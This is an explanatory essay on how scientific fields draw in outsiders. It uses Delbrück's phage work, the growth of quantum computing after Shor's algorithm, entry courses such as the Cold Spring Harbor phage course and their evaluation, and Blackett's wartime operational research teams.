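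The structure of DNA removed the best candidate for a paradox. Each base on one strand pairs with a particular base on the other, so each strand can serve as a template for a new partner. The pairing relies on ordinary chemical bonds. Delbrück recognised the structure's importance at once and told Bohr that its discovery equalled that of the atomic nucleus. But the structure was nearly the opposite of what he had gone into biology to find. Olby finds only one other molecular biologist, Gunther Stent, who seems to have shared his hope.

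In the early 1950s Delbrück turned to the senses and chose another simple organism, the fungus *Phycomyces*, whose stalks bend towards light. By then he was famous and had a permanent post at Caltech, and he organised courses on the fungus at Cold Spring Harbor, as he had on phage. But he did not find new laws there either, and no field of comparable size grew up around it. *Phycomyces* was harder to study genetically than phage, and a stalk's response to light is more complicated than the appearance of a plaque. Young researchers in the 1950s could also choose among many promising problems in molecular biology. Still, the second attempt achieved much less with the same leader and a similar strategy, which suggests that the choice of phage contributed much to the first attempt's success.

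## Giving two fields a common language, as quantum computing did

Delbrück could contribute to genetics quickly because working on phage required so little knowledge of biology. Quantum computing made quantum physics similarly accessible to computer scientists. A quantum computer calculates with the states of very small objects, such as single atoms. Theorists reduced the physics to a few mathematical rules that a computer scientist could learn in about four lectures, while physicists worked on building devices that followed those rules. But few people took up the subject until 1994, when Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer could break widely used codes.

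### From Feynman's talk to a universal machine

In a May 1981 talk, published in 1982, the physicist Richard Feynman discussed simulating physics with computers. Describing *n* quantum particles with two states each can take 2ⁿ numbers, so 50 particles can take about a quadrillion. Feynman proposed a computer built from quantum parts, which would follow the same laws as the system it simulated. He also invited computer scientists to work out what such machines could do, but few did. In *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), the physicist John Preskill writes that computer scientists at the time saw quantum physics mainly as an obstacle to making circuits smaller.

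In 1985 David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, defined a universal quantum computer mathematically and asked whether it could outperform ordinary computers on problems unrelated to physics. That was a question for computer scientists, although Deutsch was partly interested in testing the idea that many parallel worlds exist.

### The qubit and the circuit

A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. Unlike an ordinary bit, it can also be in a combination of the two:

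|ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1

The complex numbers α and β are amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Afterwards the qubit is in the measured state, so nobody can read off the amplitudes.

Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. An operation called the Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ and measuring gives a result as random as a coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring always gives 0, because the two contributions to |1⟩ cancel. A second coin toss would leave the result just as random. Quantum algorithms work by making the amplitudes of unhelpful answers cancel.

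A quantum circuit is a sequence of such gates, usually acting on one or two qubits each, with measurements to read out the answer. Computer scientists can count the gates to see how an algorithm scales, much as they count steps on an ordinary computer. Physicists can treat the same circuit as instructions for their apparatus. The algorithm's designer doesn't need to know whether the qubits are atoms or superconducting wires, and an experimenter can run the circuit without following the proof that it works. This makes the circuit a good example of the limited shared language that Galison found in trading zones.

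N. David Mermin, in *From Cbits to Qbits*, explained how he taught this language to computer scientists at Cornell University. He first wrote ordinary bits as vectors, which his students already understood, and then allowed combinations of those vectors. When he mentioned that the necessary physics took four or five lectures, the director of a physics institute replied that nothing with so short an introduction could have serious intellectual content. Mermin answered that people with no physics background had already made important contributions.

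Mermin thought computer scientists could do so because they were learning about an idealised machine made of the simplest possible quantum systems. Physics students spend years learning which features of a real experiment matter, but algorithm designers start with a model that includes only those features. Similarly, programmers don't need to understand transistors. Mermin warned, however, that building a quantum computer still takes many years' experience of quantum mechanics, so his lectures prepared computer scientists to work with physicists rather than replace them.

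Shor's experience suggests how much the common language helped. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls hearing a talk in the late 1980s about sending secret keys with quantum states. He tried to prove the method secure but gave up because he couldn't see how to put quantum mechanics into a form that allowed a rigorous proof. In 2000, after years of work on qubits and their errors, he and Preskill found a simple proof.

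### Shor's algorithm, with the number 15

The first problems on which quantum computers did better than ordinary ones were artificial. Daniel Simon found one that involved a period, the interval after which a pattern repeats. Shor sat on the conference committee that rejected Simon's paper, and had argued for accepting it. He knew that some problems in cryptography also involved periods. He worked on one of them in secret because he thought he was very unlikely to succeed, and solved it in April 1994. He solved factoring too, later in the same week that he first presented this result.

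Many codes depended on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can take an ordinary computer impossibly long. To factor 15 by Shor's method:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Find the period of its powers. Dividing 1, 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 by 15 leaves remainders of 1, 7, 4, 13 and 1, so the period is 4.
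3. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
4. Find the greatest common divisor of 15 and each of these numbers. For 48 it is 3, and for 50 it is 5.

**The quantum computer speeds up only step 2.** An ordinary computer can do the other steps quickly, even for enormous numbers. Some choices in step 1 fail, and one then has to try another number. For example, the powers of 14 have period 2, but the largest factors that 14 − 1 and 14 + 1 share with 15 are 1 and 15, which don't help to factor it.

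To find the period, the quantum computer puts many exponents into one combined state, together with the remainders they produce. Suppose it uses the exponents from 0 to 15. Measuring the remainder might give 7, which leaves only the exponents 1, 5, 9 and 13. These exponents are spaced one period apart, but measuring now would reveal just one of them. So the computer first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which converts a repeating pattern into its frequencies. The amplitudes then cancel for every result except 0, 4, 8 and 12. Dividing 4 and 12 by 16 gives ¼ and ¾, whose denominator is the period, 4. Results of 0 and 8 don't reveal the period, so the computer needs two runs on average.

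Word of the algorithm spread within days. That weekend the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani telephoned Shor to say he had heard that Shor could factor. Shor's talk had been about the other problem, but he had solved factoring by the time Vazirani called. In August the physicist Artur Ekert explained the algorithm at an atomic physics conference, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop because of the algorithm.

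### The physicists' objection

The circuit model let computer scientists ignore noise, but physicists knew how serious it was. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, raised noise as an objection in May 1994. Without error correction, a calculation of a billion steps would need each step accurate to about one part in a billion. Preskill quotes two other physicists who called quantum computing "the computer scientist's dream [but] the experimenter's nightmare". Ordinary computers correct errors by keeping copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a state usually disturbs it.

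Shor found a way round this in 1995 with ideas from coding theory, which he had picked up from colleagues at Bell Laboratories. A qubit can be spread over three as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. If one of the three flips, checking which pairs agree identifies it without revealing α or β. Errors can also change the sign of |1⟩, but a Hadamard gate turns a sign error into a flip. Shor combined the two kinds of protection in a code that stores one qubit in nine and can correct any error in a single one of them.

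The gates that correct errors also make them. By the end of 1996 several groups had proved the threshold theorem, which states that computations can be arbitrarily long if the error rate per gate is below a fixed threshold and the errors are not too strongly correlated. A code that corrects one error fails only when at least two occur, so encoding might turn an error rate *p* into, say, 100*p*². The threshold in this invented example is 1%. A rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.01% and, after another round of encoding, to 0.0001%, but a rate of 2% would rise to 4%.

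The theorem gave experimenters a definite target. In 2000 David DiVincenzo, a physicist at IBM, published five requirements for hardware. A machine needs well-understood qubits that engineers can add in large numbers, a way to set them to a known starting state, and a way to measure them individually. It also needs enough types of gates to perform any computation, and qubits that hold their states for much longer than a gate takes to run. Physicists working on atoms, light or superconductors could check their devices against the same list.

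### Papers, institutes and government money

Quantum computing was a tiny field before 1994. Shor recalls that a workshop series in Turin began with a handful of people and eventually outgrew its building. Elsevier's *Quantum computing research trends report* dates the start of rapid growth in publications to 1994 and counts more than 48,000 publications between 1982 and 2020, including those in related areas.

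Separate groups of co-authors in quantum computing began to merge into one large network when the field had only about 171 authors, according to Bettencourt and Kaiser's *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015). They counted 7,518 authors and 8,946 papers in the field up to 2005. Bettencourt and Kaiser take such a merger as a sign that researchers have come to share questions, concepts and methods. In *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), they reported that it apparently never happened in cold fusion, a discredited field with more than 1,600 authors.

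Funders may have encouraged the merger. By 2004 the US Army Research Office and an intelligence research agency were inviting proposals that combined theory with experiment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had also paid for research since the 1990s. Its research director, Gil Herrera, said it had funded "hundreds if not thousands" of doctoral students in quantum and related fields, according to MeriTalk. He also claimed that most major advances grew out of the agency's spending, but he was defending that spending, so the claim needs some caution. The NSA's own quantum research was part of a $79.7 million programme that also covered other work, according to leaked documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Seeking to Develop Quantum Computing*.

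Civilian agencies and donors also provided money. Caltech opened an institute for quantum information in 2000 with support from the National Science Foundation. The University of Waterloo in Canada opened one for quantum computing in 2002, with donations from Mike Lazaridis, a founder of the company that made the BlackBerry.

### The result or the money

Some researchers foresaw that a result about codes would attract funding. *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* quotes a paper whose authors suggested that an efficient quantum factoring algorithm would be a good way of "pumping funding" into building a quantum computer. Shor found such an algorithm within hours of their sending the final version to the editors.

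The new development in 1994 was a proof that a quantum computer could solve a problem outsiders already cared about. Simon's algorithm was a similar advance on a problem nobody needed to solve, and a leading conference rejected it. Agency funding can't explain the first wave of interest, because the 1994 workshops took place within months of the proof. A famous advocate and a useful application weren't enough either, since Feynman had supplied both in 1981.

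Money probably mattered more for the experiments, which need expensive laboratories and years of students' work. But Shor's algorithm would have attracted much less of it if physicists had still believed that noise made a quantum computer impossible. Shor credits the threshold theorem with an outburst of research on how to build one. Experimental methods were also ready. In 1995 Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller proposed making gates from trapped ions, and a group at NIST demonstrated a basic two-qubit gate with a single ion the same year. The best explanation is that Shor's result brought people in, error correction gave them reason to stay, and public money largely determined how many could do experiments.

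The problem that attracts people to a field may not be its most valuable one. Preskill expects Feynman's original application, simulating quantum systems, to matter more in the long run than factoring, because people can replace the codes that factoring would break.

### The field and its workforce in 2026

Quantum computers still can't factor numbers large enough to threaten the codes people use. In 2019 Google used a 53-qubit chip for a calculation chosen to be hard for ordinary computers, but errors were so frequent that only about one run in 500 gave a correct output. In December 2024 Google researchers reported that an encoded qubit made fewer errors as they used more physical qubits to protect it, as expected when the physical error rate is below the threshold. The US Department of Energy plans to demonstrate error-corrected machines capable of advanced scientific calculations by 2028,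 according to *Building the Quantum Workforce* (2026). Code-breakers are also still funding the field, and in June 2026 the NSA and the Army Research Office started a programme to support the American quantum industry, according to *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative* (Ligon, 2026).

The field now trains many of its own newcomers. *Program-Level Curriculum Analysis of U.S. Quantum Masters Degrees* (2026) counts 24 quantum-focused programmes at 19 American institutions. Quantum teaching has traditionally focused on physics, but companies increasingly want computer science and engineering too. Some jobs need much less theory. According to Community College Daily's *Preparing the quantum workforce* (2026), a community college in New Mexico and Sandia National Laboratories run a ten-week course for technicians with no mathematics or science prerequisites. Students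 spend about 85% of the time on practical work, including lasers and vacuum systems. Entry-level jobs typically pay $75,000 to $85,000.

It is less clear whether there is a general shortage of workers. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, a NIST official said there was one, and a National Science Foundation official said that supply lagged behind demand even though the foundation's efforts had nearly doubled the number of students and academics in the field since 2018. Both had reason to stress a shortage, because Congress was considering renewing the national quantum programme. FedScoop's *Quantum workforce isn’t meeting demand, federal officials tell lawmakers* also cites industry figures showing that the quantum job market had recently shrunk slightly in North America and Europe. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Quantum computing, competenze in affanno* describes a 2026 report by the hardware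 company QuEra, which found that universities struggle to keep the specialists they train because companies and national laboratories offer better careers.

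## Running a course that brings people into a field

An entry course is a short, usually hands-on course that prepares researchers from other fields to work in a new one. Quantum computing now has master's degrees, but a younger field has no departments to offer them, and a chemistry professor curious about such a field wouldn't enrol for a degree anyway. Max Delbrück started one of the best-known entry courses, on phage, at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island in 1945.

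### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Phage research had aroused some interest among biologists by 1945, but very few people knew its techniques, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945). Delbrück therefore offered a three-week course. In an outline mailed to prospective students, the organisers told them to plan no other work. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions, but the outline listed no biology among the prerequisites. Students needed the mathematics to count phage in diluted samples and to follow its growth.

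Six people enrolled, ranging from a graduate student in chemistry to a professor of bacteriology. They spent half a day at the bench on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and half of each following day working out what their results meant. The nine bench sessions built on one another:

- **Sessions 1–4.** Students grew a stock of phage, counted it and isolated a new phage from faeces. They also picked out resistant bacteria, purified them and tested them against several phages.
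- **Sessions 5–8.** They measured how long a phage takes to multiply inside a bacterium and how many particles come out, first roughly and then precisely.
- **Session 9.** They infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once. Usually only one kind multiplies, but Delbrück had found that closely related phages break this rule, and he was starting to investigate why that same summer.

A newcomer could thus get from basic technique to the edge of the instructor's own research in three weeks. Several students stayed on for small projects. Two of them helped test a compact electron microscope, which turned out not to be good enough for studying phage.

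The following year twelve people took the course, and they had to work in pairs to save materials. The Long Island Biological Association (1946) reported that the pairing benefited everyone, because several students were highly qualified and taught the others. The class did much better than the first one, and the instructors added more advanced experiments.

The fifteen students in the 1947 course (Long Island Biological Association, 1947) included Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Richard Roberts, one of the Carnegie physicists still looking for a biological problem. After the course, Szilard and a classmate, Aaron Novick, tried crossing two phages, but their preliminary experiments didn't answer their question.

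### How students became colleagues

Mark Adams, a bacteriologist at New York University, took the course in 1946 and taught it with Delbrück a year later. The course ran for 26 years and Delbrück was the main instructor for only the first three, so it needed successors like Adams. In the summer of 1947, Adams and a colleague also measured how infected bacteria make nucleic acid. Their results confirmed those of Seymour Cohen, Adams's classmate in the 1946 course. The phage treaty made it easier for researchers to check each other's results in this way.

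Former students recruited others. Lark (2015) recalled that Szilard advised him to spend a summer taking either the phage course or a microbiology course in California. Lark wrote to Cold Spring Harbor to ask for work to cover the tuition. The director had no job for him but passed the letter to Adams, who gave him a place.

Delbrück also organised meetings where people could keep in touch. Only eight attended the first, in Nashville in 1947. From 1950 the meetings took place at Cold Spring Harbor every year until at least 1981 and drew hundreds, according to the National Academy of Sciences. The contents list of the Long Island Biological Association (1952) shows that the laboratory was also teaching bacterial genetics by 1951. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, adds that published laboratory manuals extended the courses' influence by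 letting people who had never attended follow the same protocols.

The organisers also changed what they taught as the science changed. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* recounts that by the mid-1970s biologists could clone genes, and the phage course gave way to one called Advanced Bacterial Genetics.

### What 30 out of 130 means

Well over 400 people took the phage course in its 26 years. Of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten sessions, at least 30 (about 23%) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, which seems remarkably high for three weeks of teaching.

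The count doesn't measure the effect of the course, because some of the 30 would have entered the field anyway. People who gave up three weeks of their summer and sat a mathematics test to study phage were already interested in it. If 20 of them would have become phage workers without the course, it added ten, or about 8% of those who attended. If only five would have, it added 25, or about 19%. Nobody knows the right number. The count also leaves out some benefits, such as whatever Roberts taught his colleagues back in Washington.

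Delbrück's later workshops on the fungus *Phycomyces* provide a rough comparison. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993), he organised eight of them from 1965, each lasting about two months. They attracted more than 100 people in all, nearly as many as the first ten phage courses, but produced no comparable field. A course can't make up for the lack of a good problem to show newcomers.

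### Four later courses

In 1988, Jim Bower and Christof Koch founded Methods in Computational Neuroscience, a course at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, that teaches people to model nervous systems mathematically. The Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico, runs a summer school on complex systems such as economies, ecosystems and brains. At the Telluride workshop in Colorado, participants do neuromorphic engineering, which means building electronic devices modelled on nervous systems. Neuromatch Academy began teaching computational neuroscience online in 2020, when the pandemic had closed most summer schools.

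| Course | First year | Length | Intake | Selection | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage course | 1945 | 3 weeks | 6 to 15 in the first three years | Mathematics test | Experiments and discussion |
| Methods in Computational Neuroscience | 1988 | 4 weeks | Up to 24 | Application, with a balance of theorists and experimentalists | Lectures, computer exercises and projects |
| Santa Fe summer school | 1988 | About 4 weeks | Several dozen | Application | Lectures and group projects |
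| Telluride workshop | 1994 | About 3 weeks | Several dozen | Application | Talks and team projects, often with hardware |
| Neuromatch Academy | 2020 | 3 weeks | Over 1,000 in its first year | Application | Videos, and coding in small groups with an assistant |

The known outcomes of the four later courses are mostly projects, papers and successful former students. They show that the participants were active, but many of them would have been active elsewhere.

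Bower and Koch, who founded the Woods Hole course, reported in *Training in Methods in Computational Neuroscience* (1992) that 37 people had applied that year and that all 23 who were offered places came. Most were graduate students, in subjects from mathematics to electrical engineering. Each had a workstation, and at least one of the five teaching assistants was in the computer room from noon until midnight.

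Some of what Bower and Koch had tried in the previous four years had gone badly. Students complained about lecturers who spent most of their time on their own research. The teachers also used to leave for another workshop in the last week, when students most needed help with their projects. In 1992 the directors mostly stayed away from that workshop, and contact with students remained high to the end.

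Two improvements the directors expected to be popular made little difference. Many students had asked for a second program for simulating nerve cells, but only two used it for their projects, partly because the first program had better documentation and more ready-made code. The directors also offered an optional fifth week for finishing projects, but only one student stayed. Attentive teachers seem to have mattered more than extra software or time.

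The projects let students use what they already knew. In 1989 Ehud Ahissar tried using a circuit that decodes signals in FM radios to model how the brain interprets touch, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Methods In Computational Neuroscience Course* (1989).

The Marine Biological Laboratory asks applicants to its 2026 course, *Methods in Computational Neuroscience*, for a strong background in one discipline and some effort to learn a complementary one. Theorists and experimentalists who have worked on the same problems lecture together, and students from theoretical and experimental backgrounds often work on exercises in the same team.

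### Choices an organiser has to make

**Small or large intake.** Small courses are expensive per student. The US National Institutes of Health awarded the Woods Hole course $213,596 in 2020, according to NIH's *Training in Methods of Computational Neuroscience (MCN)* (2020). That is about $8,900 for each of 24 places, and NIH is only one of several funders. Students get long conversations with leading researchers, who can then recommend them for jobs. Neuromatch lets many more people find out whether the subject suits them, including those who can't travel or leave their families for a month. Even a field that can hire only ten newcomers a year may need to search among a thousand candidates to find the right ones.

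*The Global Challenge in Neuroscience Education and Training* (Nishi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2016) argues for teaching through experiments. It describes two eight-week laboratory courses at Woods Hole. In one, students and teachers design new experiments together instead of following written exercises. In the other, students record voltages inside nerve cells on their first evening. This takes a lot of equipment, and manufacturers lent the laboratory $23 million worth in the summer of 2016. Lectures are cheaper and cover more material. They can be enough when newcomers mainly lack concepts, as Mermin's computer scientists did, but a person who has only heard about a technique will struggle to use it alone back home.

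**Established or junior students.** Established researchers already have a laboratory, a salary and students, so they can pursue a new subject when they return home. Three members of the Chicago biochemistry faculty took the phage course together in 1946, so each returned with colleagues who knew the methods. Junior researchers have fewer commitments and more years ahead of them, but they soon need jobs. A mixed class has the advantage that Delbrück's pairs discovered by accident, and it lets junior students meet possible employers.

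Annual meetings are probably the cheapest way to keep former students in contact, and the phage group started its meetings with only eight people. Shared materials, such as standard phages or a well-documented program, let people build on each other's work between meetings. Former students can also take over the course. The directors at Woods Hole change every five years. The Fairhall Lab, a neuroscience group whose leader was one of them, identified Mark Goldman, a student in 1997, as a director from 2013. Even with all this, former students will go back to their old work if nobody in the host field is hiring, however much they enjoyed the summer.

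### Measuring a course's effect

Most organisers ask students what they thought of the course. In a survey that Nishi and colleagues describe, 99% of 612 former students of the Woods Hole laboratory courses called the experience transformative or highly worthwhile. Only 56% of those surveyed replied, so the result leaves out about 480 people. Even a complete set of replies wouldn't show what the students would have done without the course. Lists of distinguished alumni have the same weakness, since the organisers admitted those students for their promise.

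Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected doesn't solve this, because the admitted applicants were better to begin with. But applicants just above and just below the admission line are nearly alike, and only one group took the course. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. An organiser who wants to use it should:

1. Score every applicant before making any decisions, and keep the scores.
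2. Ask all applicants for permission to follow their careers, including those who will be rejected.
3. Choose the outcome in advance, such as holding a research post in the host field five years later.
4. Compare people close to the line, allowing for the fact that higher scorers tend to do better anyway.

Suppose a course admits applicants who score at least 70 marks. Five years later, 35% of applicants who scored 70 to 74 work in the field, compared with 20% of those who scored 65 to 69. The groups' average scores differ by about five marks. If each extra mark normally raises the chance of entering the field by one percentage point, the difference in scores accounts for five points of the 15-point gap, and the course's effect is about ten points.

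Small courses have too few applicants for this to work quickly. Bower and Koch turned away only 14 people in 1992, of whom perhaps five were close to the line. An organiser would need about 135 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting even the full difference between 20% and 35% by the usual statistical standard. At five a year, that would take 27 years, longer than Delbrück's phage course lasted. Several courses could pool their applicants, or organisers could choose an outcome that appears sooner, such as starting a project in the host field within a year. They could also draw lots among borderline applicants, which would still require many people but remove the need to adjust for scores.

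If the organisers want a balanced class of, say, twelve theorists and twelve experimentalists, each group has its own admission cutoff, and they have to make the comparison separately in each. Rejected applicants may also reapply the next year or study from the course's published materials, and both make the measured effect smaller than the benefit of the teaching. If an online course publishes everything, the comparison would measure only the value of live classes and classmates.

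The comparison is also weak evidence about applicants far above the line. Szilard might well have learned phage methods without a course, but a hesitant graduate student with a borderline score might not have. The borderline applicants are the ones who matter to an organiser deciding whether to add ten places, because they would fill those places.

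## Putting mixed teams on an urgent problem, as in wartime operational research

In the Second World War, British commanders had no time to run entry courses, so they put physicists, biologists and mathematicians straight to work on problems such as how to sink submarines. This was the start of operational research. The scientists worked at a military headquarters, studied how its forces used their existing equipment, and advised the commander on how to use it better. By March 1945 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had 200 scientific officers doing this, according to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

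### Blackett's first team

The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* explains that the war brought a stream of complicated new weapons, and that officers sometimes needed scientists to work out how to use them. Radar was too new for any officer to have the twenty years' experience he might have had commanding guns, so scientists had less to catch up on than in most military subjects.

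In August 1940 the army's Anti-Aircraft Command asked Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had served in the navy, to help its gunners hit German bombers. The date comes from *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography published by INFORMS, the main American society for operational research. His team, nicknamed Blackett's Circus, included three physiologists, two mathematicians, two mathematical physicists, an astrophysicist, a surveyor and an army officer. The team mixed disciplines partly because physicists were scarce. Blackett had foreseen that radar research would absorb most of the available physicists, so he looked for biologists and physiologists in the universities.

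The team spent many nights at gun sites during the raids on London. They found that even a well-adjusted radar set aimed badly if the ground sloped or if there were metal huts nearby. The army then spread mats of wire netting around the receivers to give them an even, artificial ground. At the start of the Battle of Britain, gunners fired more than 20,000 shells for each aircraft they shot down, and by 1941 they needed about 4,000. The gunners had also had more practice, so the improvement was not all due to the team's work.

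### Where a depth charge should explode

In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that hunted German submarines (U-boats). Its aircraft dropped depth charges, bombs that explode under water, usually set to go off at a depth of 100 to 150 feet. According to the Air Ministry, only about 1% of attacks up to August 1941 had definitely sunk a U-boat, another 2.5% had probably done so, and 15% had caused some damage.

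E. J. Williams, a physicist on the team, worked out why. The 100-foot setting suited a U-boat that had seen the aircraft early and dived, but by then the aircraft's crew no longer knew where the U-boat was. At 6 knots it would cover about 10 feet a second, so a minute after diving it could be 600 feet away, and a 250-pound depth charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet.

Williams then counted how often crews had found an easier target. In about 40% of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the crew knew almost exactly where it was. But a charge exploding at 100 feet with a lethal radius of 20 feet can't sink anything less than 80 feet down. Crews were missing these shallow U-boats because of the depth setting, while they missed the deep ones because they couldn't aim at them. A charge set to 25 feet would be lethal from 5 to 45 feet.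 Williams estimated that a U-boat on or just under the surface was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer.

By the usual figures, attacks on submerged U-boats sank 1% of them before the depth-charge setting changed to 25 feet and 7% afterwards. The share damaged fell from 14% to 11%, so much of the gain came from sinking boats that might otherwise have returned home damaged. Blackett later said that few tactical changes so small and simple had ever achieved so much.

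The change was less simple than he made it sound. The Air Ministry explains that the existing firing mechanism would not work at depths of less than 100 feet, and that a 25-foot version arrived only in July 1942, almost a year after the attacks that Williams analysed. Three months earlier, crews had started to receive charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The lethal region is a sphere, so a 20% larger radius gives a 73% larger volume. Because the two changes came so close together, nobody can say exactly how much the new setting contributed. By 1944, after further improvements in weapons and training, about 40% of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal.

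Williams was also not the first to see the problem. An RAF paper of December 1939 had already said that many U-boats would be near the surface and that attacks on deep ones would achieve little, and Coastal Command's staff agreed that surfaced U-boats mattered most. Williams added a count of real attacks, which showed how many good chances crews were wasting.

### How large a convoy should be

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, believed small convoys were safer. They could travel faster, because a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, and they seemed harder to find. Blackett became the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research at the end of 1941, and his team checked this belief against two years of records. Blackett reported in *Studies of War* (1962) that convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of their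 ships, while those averaging 54 had lost 1.1%.

This might have been luck, or the large convoys might have sailed on safer routes, so the team looked for a reason size should matter. Part of the reason was geometric. The ships in a circular convoy of radius *r* fill an area of π*r*², while the escorts guard a perimeter of 2π*r*. Doubling the radius makes room for four times as many ships at the same spacing but only doubles the perimeter, so about twice as many escorts can guard it with the same gaps between them.

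Suppose the navy has 120 merchant ships and 24 escorts. It can send four convoys of 30 ships with six escorts each, or one convoy of 120 with all 24. The large convoy would need only 12 escorts to be as well guarded as the small ones, so with 24 the gaps between escorts are half as wide.

A U-boat that got through also sank about the same number of ships in a large convoy as in a small one, because either offered more targets than the U-boat had time or torpedoes to sink. And U-boats were only slightly more likely to find a large convoy than a small one.

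If every convoy lost the same number of ships regardless of size, larger convoys should have lost a smaller percentage. The smaller convoys, with 32 ships, lost 2.5%, or 0.8 of a ship per convoy, and the same loss from 54 ships would be 1.5%. The large convoys actually lost 1.1%, less than this argument predicts, perhaps because they had more escorts or perhaps by chance.

The Admiralty sailed larger convoys from 1943. By then the Allies also had more escorts and long-range aircraft, so the later fall in losses doesn't measure the value of the advice. The Naval Submarine League counts operational research as one of many contributions to the U-boats' defeat.

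### Why officers could use the scientists' advice

Both analyses depended on records that scientists elsewhere could not see. In a 1941 note, which the Air Ministry reprinted, Blackett pointed out that secrecy kept combat reports, signals and track charts away from the government's technical laboratories, so anyone who wanted to analyse them had to work in or near an operations room. He added that just collecting the figures was extremely valuable, because staff often did not know what their operations were achieving.

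The scientists also needed someone who could act on their conclusions. The head of each RAF section ranked below the heads of the staff branches but could see the commander-in-chief whenever necessary. This access helped only with matters the commander controlled. Coastal Command's scientists asked for more powerful explosives in 1941, but the Admiralty decided how these were allocated and gave priority to torpedoes and other weapons.

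Results came quickly enough to guide the next decision. Six months of attacks gave Blackett's team enough data for a study, and the next six months would show whether a new tactic worked. Late advice was much less useful. The Middle East section reached full strength only after the battle of El Alamein, when the most intense period of the desert air campaign was over.

Finally, the scientists relied on officers who knew the work. CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*, an essay by the historian William Thomas, quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett rejected the picture of a bright scientist "telling the experts what to do". He considered the officers the experts. Thomas argues that scientists in wartime operational research built on the officers' reasoning by making it explicit, testing its logic and gathering data, and that the officers could usually judge for themselves whether this had helped.

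The colour of Coastal Command's aircraft is a good example. Many were black, which made them easy to see against a grey Atlantic sky. Before the scientists' section existed, one group had asked to paint the undersides of its aircraft light blue. The scientists encouraged the experiments and could explain the physics. The underside of an aircraft receives only light reflected from the sea, which is about a twentieth as bright as the sky, so it looks dark however pale the paint is. By the end of 1941 the aircraft were white underneath and on their sides.

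Working close to the officers seems to have mattered in itself. In 1943 Fighter Command's scientists moved from its headquarters at Stanmore to a site near Watford. According to the Air Ministry, their work soon fell below standard, and they later rejoined the headquarters.

The Air Ministry also reported that the most successful members were engineers and physicists, though some scientists never grasped the work and many who did well had no academic reputation. Members needed imagination, a practical outlook and an ability to win people's cooperation. The American services recruited lawyers too, because a lawyer who has worked with expert witnesses is used to mastering unfamiliar problems quickly. Mixing disciplines may therefore have helped less than choosing people who could learn from officers.

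### Advice that officers ignored and advice that was wrong

Officers sometimes made decisions without the scientists. Coastal Command chose to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge at a meeting where its research section had no representative. The Air Ministry judged the choice almost certainly a mistake. A 100-pound bomb would have been better if the command needed a replacement at all. The depth charge remained the best weapon of its kind throughout the war.

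The scientists made mistakes of their own. In 1941 Coastal Command's section promoted a bombsight for low-level attacks, wrote its instructions and visited airfields to help introduce it. The sight failed, partly because it worked only at a height fixed in advance. The section also doubted another design, which became the only successful one. Crews who judged the moment of release by eye sank more U-boats than those who used a bombsight.

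Donald Bennett commanded the RAF's Pathfinders, who marked targets for other bombers. He complained that scientists started with a conclusion and then tried to prove it. Historians have few ways to check how often he was right. The official history relies mainly on accounts that the research sections wrote about themselves after the war, which probably cover successful advice more fully than failed advice.

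### The scientists go home

An emergency can pull scientists into new work quickly, as COVID-19 did in 2020, but only while it lasts. After the war Blackett returned to physics, won the 1948 Nobel Prize mainly for his earlier work on particle detectors, and began to study the earth's magnetism. He wrote the opening article for the first journal of operational research but otherwise took no part in the new profession, according to INFORMS. John Kendrew, who had taught Coastal Command's squadrons about radar and later led research sections overseas, went on to study the structure of proteins. Others stayed, including H. R. Hulme, an astronomer who took over from Blackett at the Admiralty and became the Air Ministry's scientific adviser in 1946.

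The Air Ministry hoped that scientists would keep moving between universities and military research. It knew that secrecy and the lack of time for original work would put off many of the best scientists, and considered ways to make the posts more attractive. This exchange proved largely impractical, and for some years most of the leading people in military operational research were those who had learned it during the war.

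Scientists who left operational research could still have a lasting effect on government. Fortun and Schweber argue in *Scientists and the State* that the Second World War permanently changed the character of science, and that engineers and scientists, particularly physicists, changed their relationship with the state through their work. Blackett advised the Labour Party, and in 1964 he helped create a Ministry of Technology and became its chief scientific adviser. A recruiter who counted only those who stayed in operational research would miss such effects.

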